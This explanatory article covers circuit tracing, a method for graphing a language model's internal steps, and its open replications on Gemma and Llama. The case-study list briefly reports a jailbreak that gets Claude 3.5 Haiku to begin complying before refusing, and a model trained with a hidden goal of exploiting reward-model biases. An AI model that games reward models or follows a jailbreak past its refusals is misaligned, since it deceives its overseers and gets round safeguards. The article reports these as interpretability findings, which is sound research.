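# Open replications of circuit tracing on open-weight language models

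## The method and the results to be replicated (March 2025)

Circuit tracing is a method for drawing a graph of the internal steps a language model takes to produce its next word. Researchers at Anthropic published it on 27 March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it mainly on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Among other findings, it reports that Haiku selects a rhyming word before it begins the line that will end with that word.

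Outsiders could not rerun these experiments because Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. They can instead study open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and inspect. The relevant ones here are Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's older GPT-2. Since the spring of 2025, several groups have rebuilt the method on these models and looked for the same mechanisms.

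### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A graph in circuit tracing covers one such run and the single token that results.

Each token position has its own long vector of numbers, called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a fixed vector for that token, and each layer in turn adds to it. A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a set of weights over that position and earlier ones, called the attention pattern, and uses them to add a mix of transformed information from those positions. The MLP processes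 each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. Normalisation steps in between rescale the vector to a standard size. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for each vocabulary item, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

A typical neuron in a language model responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain an output in terms of individual neurons. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons and so spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are learned directions in a model's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input). A feature is active on few inputs and ideally stands for one concept. Researchers find features with an auxiliary network. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder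 (SAE), which represents the activations at one point in the model using a few active features.

SAEs are awkward for tracing circuits. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda pointed out that an interpretable feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and that tracing an influence from a feature below an MLP layer to one above it requires accounting for all of them. A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to predict an MLP layer's output from its input through a few active features, which replace the neurons. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) imitates only one MLP layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has features that read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones.

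### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues start by training a CLT. Write $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ for the output of that layer's MLP. The CLT computes feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and from them a reconstruction $\hat y^{\ell}$:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

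The encoder $W_{enc}$ measures how much of each feature's direction the residual stream contains. JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The decoders $W_{dec}$ turn active features back into contributions to MLP outputs, and the sum over $\ell'$ makes the transcoder cross-layer. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat y$ and $y$, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token (the L0), and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%.

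The method takes a lot of computing time, and Ameisen and colleagues estimated how much for models that outsiders might use. A CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take roughly 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics chip, and one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. They added that a group that finds PLTs easier could expect interesting results from those too, and that even raw neurons should yield something.

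Swapping the MLP layers for the trained transcoder gives the replacement model, which only roughly matches the original. On test prompts that the 18-layer model completes correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the best replacement model had the same top token half of the time. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They add to each MLP output a correction term equal to the transcoder's error there, and they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values the original model computed on that prompt. By construction, the local replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues say this does not guarantee that it computes its output in the same way.

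Freezing has a purpose: with attention and normalisation held still, and the transcoder bridging the MLPs, every direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear. The attribution graph is a record of these effects. Its nodes are the embeddings of the input tokens, the active features, the candidate output tokens and the error nodes, which stand for the parts of the MLP outputs that the transcoder failed to reproduce. An error node has no inputs and no interpretation. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a linear weight:

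$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell}\; W_{enc,\,t}$$

Here $W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is the vector that the source feature writes at layer $\ell$, and $W_{enc,\,t}$ is the direction that the target feature reads. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ maps the source's output to the target's input through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges arriving at a feature sum to its input before the threshold. Earlier methods of finding feature circuits had to switch off features one at a time or use gradient approximations. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, explain that freezing these components makes it possible to compute all of a target's incoming edges exactly with one backward pass. The edges are exact only given the attention pattern, so the graph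 shows what information moved from one token to another but not why attention moved it.

A toy case with invented numbers may help. Take the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and suppose that only three features matter. A "Dallas" feature has activation 4 and a "state" feature has activation 2. Both feed a "Texas" feature whose threshold is 1.5, with weights 0.5 and 0.3, and an error node contributes another 0.4. The input to "Texas" is then

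$$4 \times 0.5 \;+\; 2 \times 0.3 \;+\; 0.4 \;=\; 2.0 + 0.6 + 0.4 \;=\; 3.0$$

which clears the threshold, so "Texas" is active at 3.0. Let "Texas" feed the output "Austin" with weight 0.6, and let "Dallas" also feed it directly with weight 0.05. The logit for "Austin" receives 1.8 by way of Texas and 0.2 by the shortcut.

If an experimenter switches "Dallas" off, the input to "Texas" falls by two thirds to 1.0. This is below the threshold, so "Texas" becomes completely inactive instead of dropping by two thirds, and "Austin" loses all its input. The edges show how much each feature contributed on this run, but they are a poor guide to what would happen on a different one, which is one reason the method needs experiments at the end.

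Real graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so they are pruned. The algorithm takes the absolute value of each edge and scales the inputs of every node to sum to 1. It then multiplies the edges along each path to the output and adds up the products. In the toy case, "Dallas" has an influence of 0.7 on "Austin" (0.1 directly and 0.6 through "Texas"), "state" has 0.18 and the error node has 0.12. A graph's replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs from the input through features rather than error nodes. Here it is 0.88 if the tokens fully account for "Dallas" and "state". On a sample prompt from patent prose, the 18-layer model's graph scored 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with PLTs. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence, then the edges that carry about 98% of what is left. This reduces the number of nodes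 about tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold.

A person then labels each remaining feature using the graph viewer, which shows the text snippets on which the feature is most active and the output tokens it promotes most. The person also groups features that play the same role into a supernode. For example, on a prompt about a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but they go into one supernode because only the initial D matters for the acronym. The team tried to automate this grouping but found no method that covered the cases it needed, so two careful readers could draw somewhat different diagrams from the same graph.

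### Testing the graph on the real model

A graph built this way is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it with interventions, changing a feature or activation while the model runs to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues use a method they call constrained patching. They multiply the features of a supernode by some factor, compute the resulting MLP outputs over a range of layers, clamp the outputs to those values, and let the original model run on from there with its attention patterns still frozen. Turning a feature off often changed the prediction too little, so they commonly set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. They also usually swept over layers and kept the one with the largest effect.

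If the graph has feature A driving B, B driving C, and C driving the output, then suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, because the same linear weights produce both the edge and the effect. The real test is whether C and the output also change. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. This makes the graphs a useful source of hypotheses, but it does not establish that any particular edge is correct. Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's output. They also estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

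### The case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku

There are ten. Leaving the rhymes for last:

- Multi-step reasoning. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" by way of features for Texas, alongside a direct shortcut from Dallas. When the team suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the top answer went from "Austin" at 98% to "Sacramento" at 97%.
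- Several languages. Asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, Haiku uses largely the same features for smallness and for oppositeness, with separate features choosing the language of the answer. English keeps a privileged place as the default output.
- Addition. For 36+59 one pathway estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out that a 6 and a 9 give a final 5, and the two combine into 95. Asked how it got there, Haiku describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one.
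- Medical diagnosis. Given a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and other symptoms, Haiku activates features for preeclampsia, a word that the prompt does not contain, and proposes asking about visual disturbances. With those features suppressed it proposes asking about decreased appetite.
- Known and unknown names. "Can't answer" features are on by default in conversations, and features for familiar names switch them off. By forcing the "known answer" features on, the researchers got Haiku to name a sport for Michael Batkin, of whom it has no record.
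- Refusals. General "harmful request" features gather input from many features for specific harms. The authors suspect that fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, wired them together.
- A jailbreak, meaning a prompt built to get round the model's refusals. Haiku spells out "BOMB" from the initials of a nonsense phrase without ever representing the word internally, begins to comply, and refuses only once it can start a new sentence.
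- Written reasoning. Haiku really does compute the square root of 0.64 in the way it writes down. For the cosine of a large number it makes up a value or, if the user has suggested an answer, works backwards from that.
- A hidden goal. The team traced a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the systems that score outputs during training. A feature for those biases was active in all 100 of the test dialogues, whatever their topic.

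### The carrot, the rabbit and the habit

The prompt contains a request for a rhyming couplet and the couplet's first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" when it takes the most likely token at each step.

A model could write a rhyming line in two ways. It could improvise, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then finding a last word that fits both the sense and the rhyme. Or it could have a candidate for the last word before starting the line and write towards it. Improvisation seems to suit a next-token predictor, and the team expected to find it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for lay readers, reports that they had set out to show that the model did not plan.

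The researchers computed the graph for the token "rabbit" and found important nodes on the line break, before the first word of the second line. Features active on the "it" of "grab it" feed into features for rhymes with that sound, which feed into features for "rabbit" and "habit", both active on the line break. These then feed into features that promote "rabbit" at the end of the line, seven words later. The "rabbit" feature is the ordinary kind that responds when the word appears in a text.

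Then came the interventions, all made at the line break. In one set the researchers kept the line up to "starving" and looked only at how it ended. In another they let the model write the whole second line afresh, 500 times per condition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* has these figures for the most frequent endings:

| Change at the line break | Ending after "His hunger was like a starving" | Last word when the whole line is new |
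|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, then many at 1% |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
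| Suppress the "it" rhyme, inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

The team tried the "green" injection at each token in turn, and it raised the chance of ending in "green" only when applied at the line break.

The team also traced the token "like", in the middle of the line, to see whether the planned word shapes the words before it. In that graph, the same "rabbit" features on the line break promote features for comparisons such as "like a ...". When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model continued "His hunger was" with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". The lines that end in "green" also tend to lead up to it sensibly, which would be odd if the injection had only forced a final word.

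Later tests rely on the distinction between forward and backward planning. Forward planning is holding an internal representation of a later word that causes that word to be produced. Backward planning is choosing the words in between so that they lead to the planned word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) formally defines planning as requiring both. It gives the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" as an example of forward planning without backward planning. A model may well represent "Austin" as early as the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from producing "Austin". But this isn't backward planning, because the word "is" would have come next anyway.

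The evidence for forward planning on this couplet is strong, because suppressing one word's features nearly eliminates that word and the effect has a definite location. The evidence for backward planning is weaker, since it rests on one traced word, one changed continuation and how the resampled lines look. The table also shows that suppressing "rabbit" clearly shifts the model to "habit" only when the line already runs "His hunger was like a starving". When the model writes the whole line, "habit" does not become more common (34% before, 26% after), and more lines end in plain "it" instead.

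Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model hadn't planned the other half or their CLT lacked the features. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" produced a line ending in the injected word 70% of the time. One of the sample lines printed with the successes ends in "hare", so the scoring may have been a little lenient. The injections were also strong, with "green" injected in the couplet at 5 to 15 times its maximum normal activation.

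### What was closed, and what replication can mean

Anthropic released neither Haiku's weights nor the 30-million-feature CLT, which would be of little use without the weights. It did publish the equations, training advice, pseudocode for pruning, the graph viewer's code under an open licence, and interactive versions of the graphs. In April 2025, an outsider could click through the graph behind "rabbit" but could not compute a new graph, suppress a feature or try another poem. No public implementation of the attribution algorithm existed when Hanna and colleagues began work on their library.

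A replicator can re-implement the method by writing the attribution code, training transcoders for an open model or using existing ones, and checking whether the resulting graphs are readable and hold up under intervention. Success would show that the published description is sufficient and that the technique does not depend on something peculiar to Anthropic's models, but it would not test the claims about Haiku. Who does the work also matters. The circuit-tracer library has ties to the original team, since by Anthropic's account two Anthropic Fellows developed it with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors.

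A replicator can also look for the same mechanism in another model, for example by testing whether Gemma identifies Texas as an intermediate step before answering Austin. Lindsey and colleagues listed this among their open questions. A positive result makes it more likely that the mechanism is common to language models trained in the usual way. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the open model may be too small to have the ability, or its transcoders may have no feature for the intermediate step. Even if the mechanism is absent from another model, that can't refute the original findings, which Lindsey and colleagues offered as existence proofs about one model, but it can limit how far anyone should generalise from Haiku.

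The remaining option is to test the same claim by another method. Anthropic's interventions act on the real model, but they push it along directions taken from the transcoder, so researchers use the same tool both to propose the mechanism and to help confirm it. Activation patching needs no transcoder. The experimenter replaces an activation from one run with the matching activation from another run and observes the effect. For example, the activation at the line break after "grab it" could be replaced with the one at the line break after a line that calls for a different rhyme. Because the two methods are so different, agreement between them would be stronger evidence than another graph. The second method does have to be causal. Many earlier studies trained a probe, a small classifier, to read future words off a model's activations, and took success as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen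 object that a probe would do equally well on a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, because the later tokens are perfectly predictable even though nobody would say the model is planning.

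## The library, the graph explorer and the first reproduced findings (May 2025)

On 29 May 2025, two months after the two papers came out, Anthropic released tools that draw attribution graphs for open-weight models. One is circuit-tracer, a Python library that computes the graphs and runs interventions. The other is a graph explorer on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the features of language models. Visitors to the explorer can enter a prompt and get its graph without writing code or installing anything.

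Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the library to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski of the Anthropic Fellows programme, which funds and mentors researchers from outside the company. Their mentors, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, are the first authors of the two original papers. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built the explorer under Johnny Lin and Curt Tigges. The first graphs of Gemma also depended on Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 2 that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024.

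In *The Utility of Interpretability*, a Latent Space podcast episode from June 2025, Ameisen argued that this kind of research is easy to enter because it needs little computing power. Much of it uses open models, some small enough to load on a laptop. But outsiders had lacked working code for the new method and transcoders to run it on.

### What the library includes

Hanna and colleagues described the library's design at a workshop in November 2025. They divide the study of feature circuits into four tasks: training the auxiliary networks, finding the circuit, displaying and labelling it, and testing it by intervention. Several libraries could already train the networks, but only feature-circuits covered any of the other tasks, and it had no interactive labelling. Earlier software also required users to assemble a dataset of examples and a measure of success before it could find a circuit,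 and open-source work had not gone beyond models of 2 billion parameters. circuit-tracer needs only one prompt and works on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

It leaves out the first job, because training transcoders is expensive and other libraries handle it. A user can therefore trace circuits only in a model for which someone has trained a transcoder at every MLP layer. By November 2025 these were available:

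| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind) | two sets, with 426,000 and 2.5 million features |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | one set | one set, with 524,000 features |
| Qwen 3, 0.6B to 14B | one set for each of five sizes | none |

The library's own team trained all of these transcoders except Gemma Scope. Releases since January 2026 have added transcoders for larger models. Users can also add their own by uploading the weights, a file specifying where in the model each transcoder reads and writes, and text examples that activate each feature.

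The first version supported only per-layer transcoders (PLTs). Support for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) came in early August 2025 with version 0.2.0, which *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced along with new features for the explorer. Graphs from the first two months therefore use PLTs, which had performed worse than CLTs in Anthropic's own comparison.

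The main engineering problem with CLTs is their size. Each feature has a separate output vector for its own layer and for every later one. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a 2,304-dimensional residual stream. If the 2.5 million features are spread evenly over the layers, each has 13.5 output vectors on average, for a total of about 78 billion parameters, roughly thirty times as many as the model itself. circuit-tracer keeps the output vectors on disk and loads them onto the GPU only when it needs them, so its total GPU memory use is close to that of the model alone.

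Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 GB of graphics memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. Google Colab, which runs code on Google's machines through a browser, offers a 15 GB chip for free. People without suitable hardware can therefore use it to trace and test circuits in Gemma 2 2B, but the free machines have too little memory for the other models.

### A session from prompt to intervention

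The user first names a model and a set of transcoders, and the library loads both into one object called a ReplacementModel. This object extends TransformerLens, a popular library for inspecting the internals of language models, so users can run any experiment that TransformerLens allows. An alternative back end, NNSight, supports more models but runs more slowly.

Next the user supplies a prompt, and the library runs the model on it to choose which output tokens the graph should explain. It takes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 0.95 of the probability. One token would be enough for Haiku on the Dallas prompt, where it gave "Austin" 98%. Gemma 2 2B spreads its probability much more widely. In the example below, its top five tokens total 0.648, and none of the next five can exceed 0.036, so the top ten cover at most 0.828 and the graph would include all ten.

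A user can also ask for a graph of something other than single tokens, such as the difference between two logits. This helps explain why a model prefers one answer to another, because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out.

The library then works backwards from the chosen outputs and computes the direct effects among tokens, features, error nodes and outputs. The number of active features grows in proportion to prompt length, so the table of effects between them grows with the square of that length. Users can therefore limit the number of nodes. In a later version, Hanna and colleagues set the default limit to 7,500 features.

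Even a short prompt produces a graph with too many nodes to read, so it has to be pruned. The worked example in the library's paper keeps the nodes that carry 0.8 of the influence on the output and the edges that carry 0.95. Hanna and colleagues set the command-line default for edges at 0.98, as in the original method. These values are only starting points, and the link to the team's own Dallas graph sets the pruning threshold at 0.6, which hides much more of the graph.

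Users annotate graphs in the viewer that Anthropic published in March. One pane shows the whole graph. When the user clicks on a node, a second pane lists the nodes that affect it most and the nodes it affects most, and a third shows the text snippets and promoted tokens that the user relies on to choose a label. The user also pins nodes that seem important, and a fourth pane shows these with any supernodes and the edges between them. The page's URL stores all these choices, so a colleague who opens the link sees the same labelled circuit, and a script can use the URL to find which features to change.

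Labelling is slow. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a LessWrong post, cites an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced user. Its author had spent several days annotating activations by hand before looking for a way to automate the work. Hanna and colleagues call labelling and grouping "highly manual processes" and suggest that both may have to be automated before anyone can combine the graphs of many prompts into an account of how a model does a whole task, which nobody yet knows how to do.

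In the last step, intervention, the user specifies a layer, a token position, a feature number and a new value. For example, the entry (8, 3, 3829, 5.0) sets feature 3829 of layer 8 to 5.0 at position 3. The library returns the new logits and the new activations of all the features, so the user can check whether the intermediate steps changed along with the answer. It can also hold the change in place while the model generates a longer text. Intervention doesn't require a graph, so a user who already suspects that a feature matters can change it directly.

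### Three kinds of patching

When an experimenter changes a feature, the rest of the model may respond, and the experimenter has to decide how much of that response to allow. Hanna and colleagues implement three options. The toy circuit from the previous section shows how much the choice can matter. In it, "Dallas" feeds "Texas", "Texas" feeds "Austin", and "Dallas" also has a weak direct edge to "Austin", whose logit is 2.0. Suppose the "Dallas" feature is in layer 5, the "Texas" feature is in layer 12, and the experimenter switches "Dallas" off.

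Direct-effects patching holds everything else at its original value, including the output of every other MLP feature. "Texas" stays at 3.0, and the "Austin" logit loses only the direct contribution of 0.2, falling to 1.8. This measures the same effect as an edge in the graph, so it can confirm the graph's arithmetic but cannot show what the model would do if the feature were really absent.

In iterative patching, the library's default, each later layer recomputes its output from the altered input. As in the earlier calculation, "Texas" then drops below its threshold and becomes inactive, and the logit for "Austin" falls to zero.

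Constrained patching, the method used in the original papers, lies between the two because the rest of the model can respond only after the chosen range of layers. With a range of layers 5 to 10, "Texas" is outside the range and responds, and "Austin" falls to zero. If the range is layers 5 to 14, "Texas" cannot respond and "Austin" loses only 0.2. The layer range is therefore an essential part of any reported result, since it can determine whether the same change to the same feature has a large or small effect.

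Constrained patching uses a range of layers because a CLT feature writes to many layers. If an experimenter adds the feature's changed output at layer 5 and lets the layer-6 MLP respond, that MLP may already produce part of the change that the feature is supposed to write at layer 6. Adding the feature's own layer-6 output would then count the effect twice. Constrained patching avoids this by ignoring what the MLPs inside the range would have done.

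### The graph explorer

Neuronpedia runs the same library on its own machines. Lin (2025) described the site in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, two weeks after the release. Visitors can generate a graph for a new prompt in a few seconds, hover over a feature to read its description, and save a labelled graph or share it as a link. Researchers with other models or other code can upload graphs in a common format. By the time of Lin's post, the company Goodfire had uploaded a graph of GPT-2, and the non-profit EleutherAI had uploaded one of a small four-layer model. The explorer also displays Anthropic's graphs of Haiku, so visitors can compare them with Gemma's in the same viewer.

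At first the explorer could draw new graphs only for Gemma 2 2B, using the Gemma Scope transcoders, and interventions required writing code. In August 2025 Decode Research added interventions on Gemma through the web page. It also added graphs for Qwen 3 4B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Lin gave a limit of 64 tokens per prompt for Qwen, which leaves little room for written reasoning, and interventions on Qwen were not yet available.

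Unlike the library, the explorer comes with labels written by another language model. These save time but can mislead. For feature 5943 in layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia's older labelling method gave a language model the words on which the feature was most active, and produced a label that mixed locations, political words and code. Lin introduced a new method that also uses the tokens the feature promotes, and it produced the label "cities". The same feature appears in the Dallas graph, where the library's team put it in a supernode called "capital cities / say a capital city". The team's label is the most useful for understanding that prompt, but it also depends most on what the labellers expected to find.

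In other cases the older method failed to identify what a feature does. Even with a strong model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing the labelling, it labelled one feature "citation numbers". In every example, the token after the most active one was "8", and the new method labelled the feature "say 8". Someone looking for planning would want to find features that prepare a coming word, but labels based only on the words that activate a feature tend to miss this role.

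Visitors made almost 5,000 graphs in the first two weeks. Use then slowed considerably. In their section of *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint publication by five organisations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen (2025) reported a total of over 7,000 by August. These totals show that the tool worked for many people, but many of the graphs may never have been studied or tested.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin in Gemma 2 2B

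For their first case study, Hanna and colleagues took the best-known example of multi-step reasoning in Haiku. They gave Gemma 2 2B the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and computed its graph with the CLT of 2.5 million features. After labelling the features by hand, they found a group for Texas, although the prompt does not mention Texas. When they repeated the procedure with Oakland in place of Dallas, they found a group for California.

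They then tried to exchange one state for the other. On the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 at the word "Dallas" and set the California features to 10 times their original value. That value presumably comes from the Oakland prompt, since California features should be inactive on the Dallas one. They used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21, a range late enough in the model for all the changed features to have an effect. These were the five most likely next tokens before and after the change:

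| Before | Probability | After | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | Sacramento | 0.303 |
| not | 0.077 | San | 0.112 |
| the | 0.053 | Austin | 0.087 |
| Texas | 0.041 | not | 0.077 |
| Fort | 0.036 | the | 0.041 |

The top answer changes from the capital of Texas to the capital of California, as it did in Haiku, but the effect is less clean. Haiku put almost all of its probability on "Sacramento", whereas Gemma puts less than a third there and still gives "Austin" nearly 9%. The second-place token, "San", is probably the start of San Francisco or San Diego, just as "Fort" in the original list is probably the start of Fort Worth. In both conditions, then, Gemma gets the state right but gives some of its probability to cities other than the capital.

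The intervention mostly shifted probability from Texan answers to Californian ones. In the rest of the table, "not" has exactly the same probability before and after, and the probability of "the" hardly changes. This suggests that the intervention did not disrupt the model so badly that its predictions stopped making sense.

The result is less certain as evidence of multi-step reasoning, because the intervention was strong. Setting the California features to ten times their normal activation put the model in a state that it would never reach on ordinary text. The features might promote "Sacramento" directly because the word often appears near "California", without the model looking up a capital. The case study did not check for this, for example by making the same change on a prompt that asks for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If the model uses the state as an intermediate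 step, the answer to that prompt should become "Los Angeles".

Lin found some further evidence by using the explorer on the same prompt. When Lin suppressed the Texas features without adding any for another state, the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York. When Lin suppressed the "capital" features, it answered "Texas". Adding a California feature again gave "Sacramento". The first two results are more informative than the third because neither intervention points to the answer the model gave. The model still names a capital when the state is suppressed and names the state when the request for a capital is suppressed, as one would expect if it combines two separate pieces of information. Lin says the results don't prove the proposed circuit correct but are "pretty strong evidence" for it.

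The published account leaves two details unclear. The first is which prompt was used. The text gives it as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", but the chart of probabilities gives "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The figures probably belong to the wording in the text, since "not" is a natural word after "Dallas is" and a very odd one after "has its capital in". The conclusion is much the same either way, but anyone trying to reproduce the exact figure of 0.441 needs to know which prompt to use.

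The other concerns the transcoders. According to the text, the team used the CLT, but Neuronpedia lists the graph that Hanna and colleagues link to under the Gemma Scope PLTs. That graph has six Texas features on the word "Dallas", spread from layer 4 to layer 20. It also has five features on "capital", two on "state", and four on the final "is" that prepare the name of a capital city. A reader who follows the link will therefore see a similar circuit, but not the features the team changed. If both accounts are right, though, the Texas step appears with two sets of transcoders that different organisations trained separately, so it is less likely to be an artefact of either one.

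### Michael Jordan in Spanish

The second case study revisits the finding that Haiku has separate features for the content and the language of its output. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays", and this time built the graph with the Gemma Scope PLTs. The graph contains one group of features for basketball and another for Spanish or other non-English text.

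In the labelled graph, the language group has 13 features, all active on the last word of the prompt and located in layers 17 to 25, the final third of the model. The six basketball entries begin much earlier, with one on the word "Jordan" in layer 1. Information about the sport is therefore present almost as soon as the model processes the name, while the features that mark the language appear only near the output. This is consistent with the findings from Haiku, where language-specific features determine how an answer is expressed.

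The team suppressed Spanish without substituting another language. They set the Spanish features to −2 times their original value at every position except the start-of-text token, and kept them there while the model generated its continuation. This changed the continuation from "baloncesto en la NBA" to "basket for the Boston Celtics".

The sport stayed the same and the language changed, as the graph predicts. However, there is only one sample in each condition, and the output is unmistakably English only from "for the" onward, because Spanish speakers also use "basket" for the game. The model also made a factual mistake, since Jordan never played for the Celtics. That may be chance, as a small model makes such mistakes anyway, or the intervention may have damaged more than the choice of language. Many samples from each condition would settle it.

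This experiment reproduces only half of the original finding. The other half was that Haiku uses many of the same features to represent meaning in different languages. The experiment used a single Spanish prompt, so it shows that Gemma represents language and content separately, but not whether Gemma would use the same basketball features in English. Outside researchers later investigated that question with the released tools.

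Google DeepMind trained and published the transcoders in 2024, before attribution graphs of this kind existed. Nobody could therefore have adjusted them to make the experiment succeed, which makes this case stronger.

### The notebooks and the evidence from Llama

The library comes with notebooks that combine explanations with code the reader can rerun. The main tutorial reproduces two of the Haiku findings on Gemma 2 2B. Two more notebooks, one for Gemma and one for Llama 3.2 1B, start from graphs the team had labelled and use interventions to check the labels. Anthropic said the team had studied multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in these two models. It also posted unanalysed graphs and invited others to work on them.

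The Llama results are potentially important because they come from a second model, made by a different company and with half as many parameters. If a model that small also identifies the state as an intermediate step before naming its capital, the mechanism is probably common. But the evidence is harder to assess than for Gemma, because both case studies in Hanna and colleagues' paper use Gemma and the Llama experiments are documented only in the notebook. Anyone who wants to rerun them needs their own GPU, since the Llama notebook is the only one that will not run on Colab, according to Hanna and colleagues. The Llama transcoders also came from the library's team, whereas Gemma's first set came from Google.

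A later notebook traces Google's instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B with transcoders trained on the base model. This can work only to the extent that fine-tuning preserves the base model's features. If it does work, researchers can study assistants without training new transcoders for each one.

These early results are all limited by the team's choice of prompts. The Dallas prompt had already worked on Haiku, and the team did not report how many other prompts produced an unreadable graph or a failed intervention. For Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues had estimated that about a quarter of prompts yielded a satisfying explanation. There is no comparable figure for Gemma or Llama, so the case studies show that the mechanisms can occur in small open models, but not how regularly they do.

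The people who reproduced the findings were also not independent of the original work. The library's paper has four authors, two of whom had led the original studies. Three gave Anthropic as their affiliation, and the fourth, Hanna, was at the University of Amsterdam. This overlap matters most for labelling, because someone who knows the Haiku graphs will be looking for a Texas feature and may be quick to recognise one. The intervention test reduces this risk somewhat, because changing a group of features with the wrong label should not turn "Austin" into "Sacramento". Publishing the Gemma graph reduces it further, because a sceptical reader can open it, look at the texts behind each label and try a different grouping.

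Most of the Haiku findings, including those on rhyming, remained untested at this stage. Hanna and colleagues pointed out that refusals, jailbreaks and unfaithful written reasoning had received case studies but no systematic study with circuits. Small models are a poor starting point for studying some of these behaviors. A model of 1 or 2 billion parameters without assistant training does not reliably refuse requests, so it may have no refusal circuit.

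## Separate implementations and the joint report (summer 2025)

While the circuit-tracer team worked on Gemma and Llama, two other organisations wrote their own code for the method. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried it on a task that other researchers had already partly explained with other methods. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released libraries for training transcoders and drawing graphs. In August 2025 both joined Anthropic, Decode Research and Google DeepMind in writing *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a long report published on Neuronpedia that compares many kinds of transcoder and discusses what the graphs miss.

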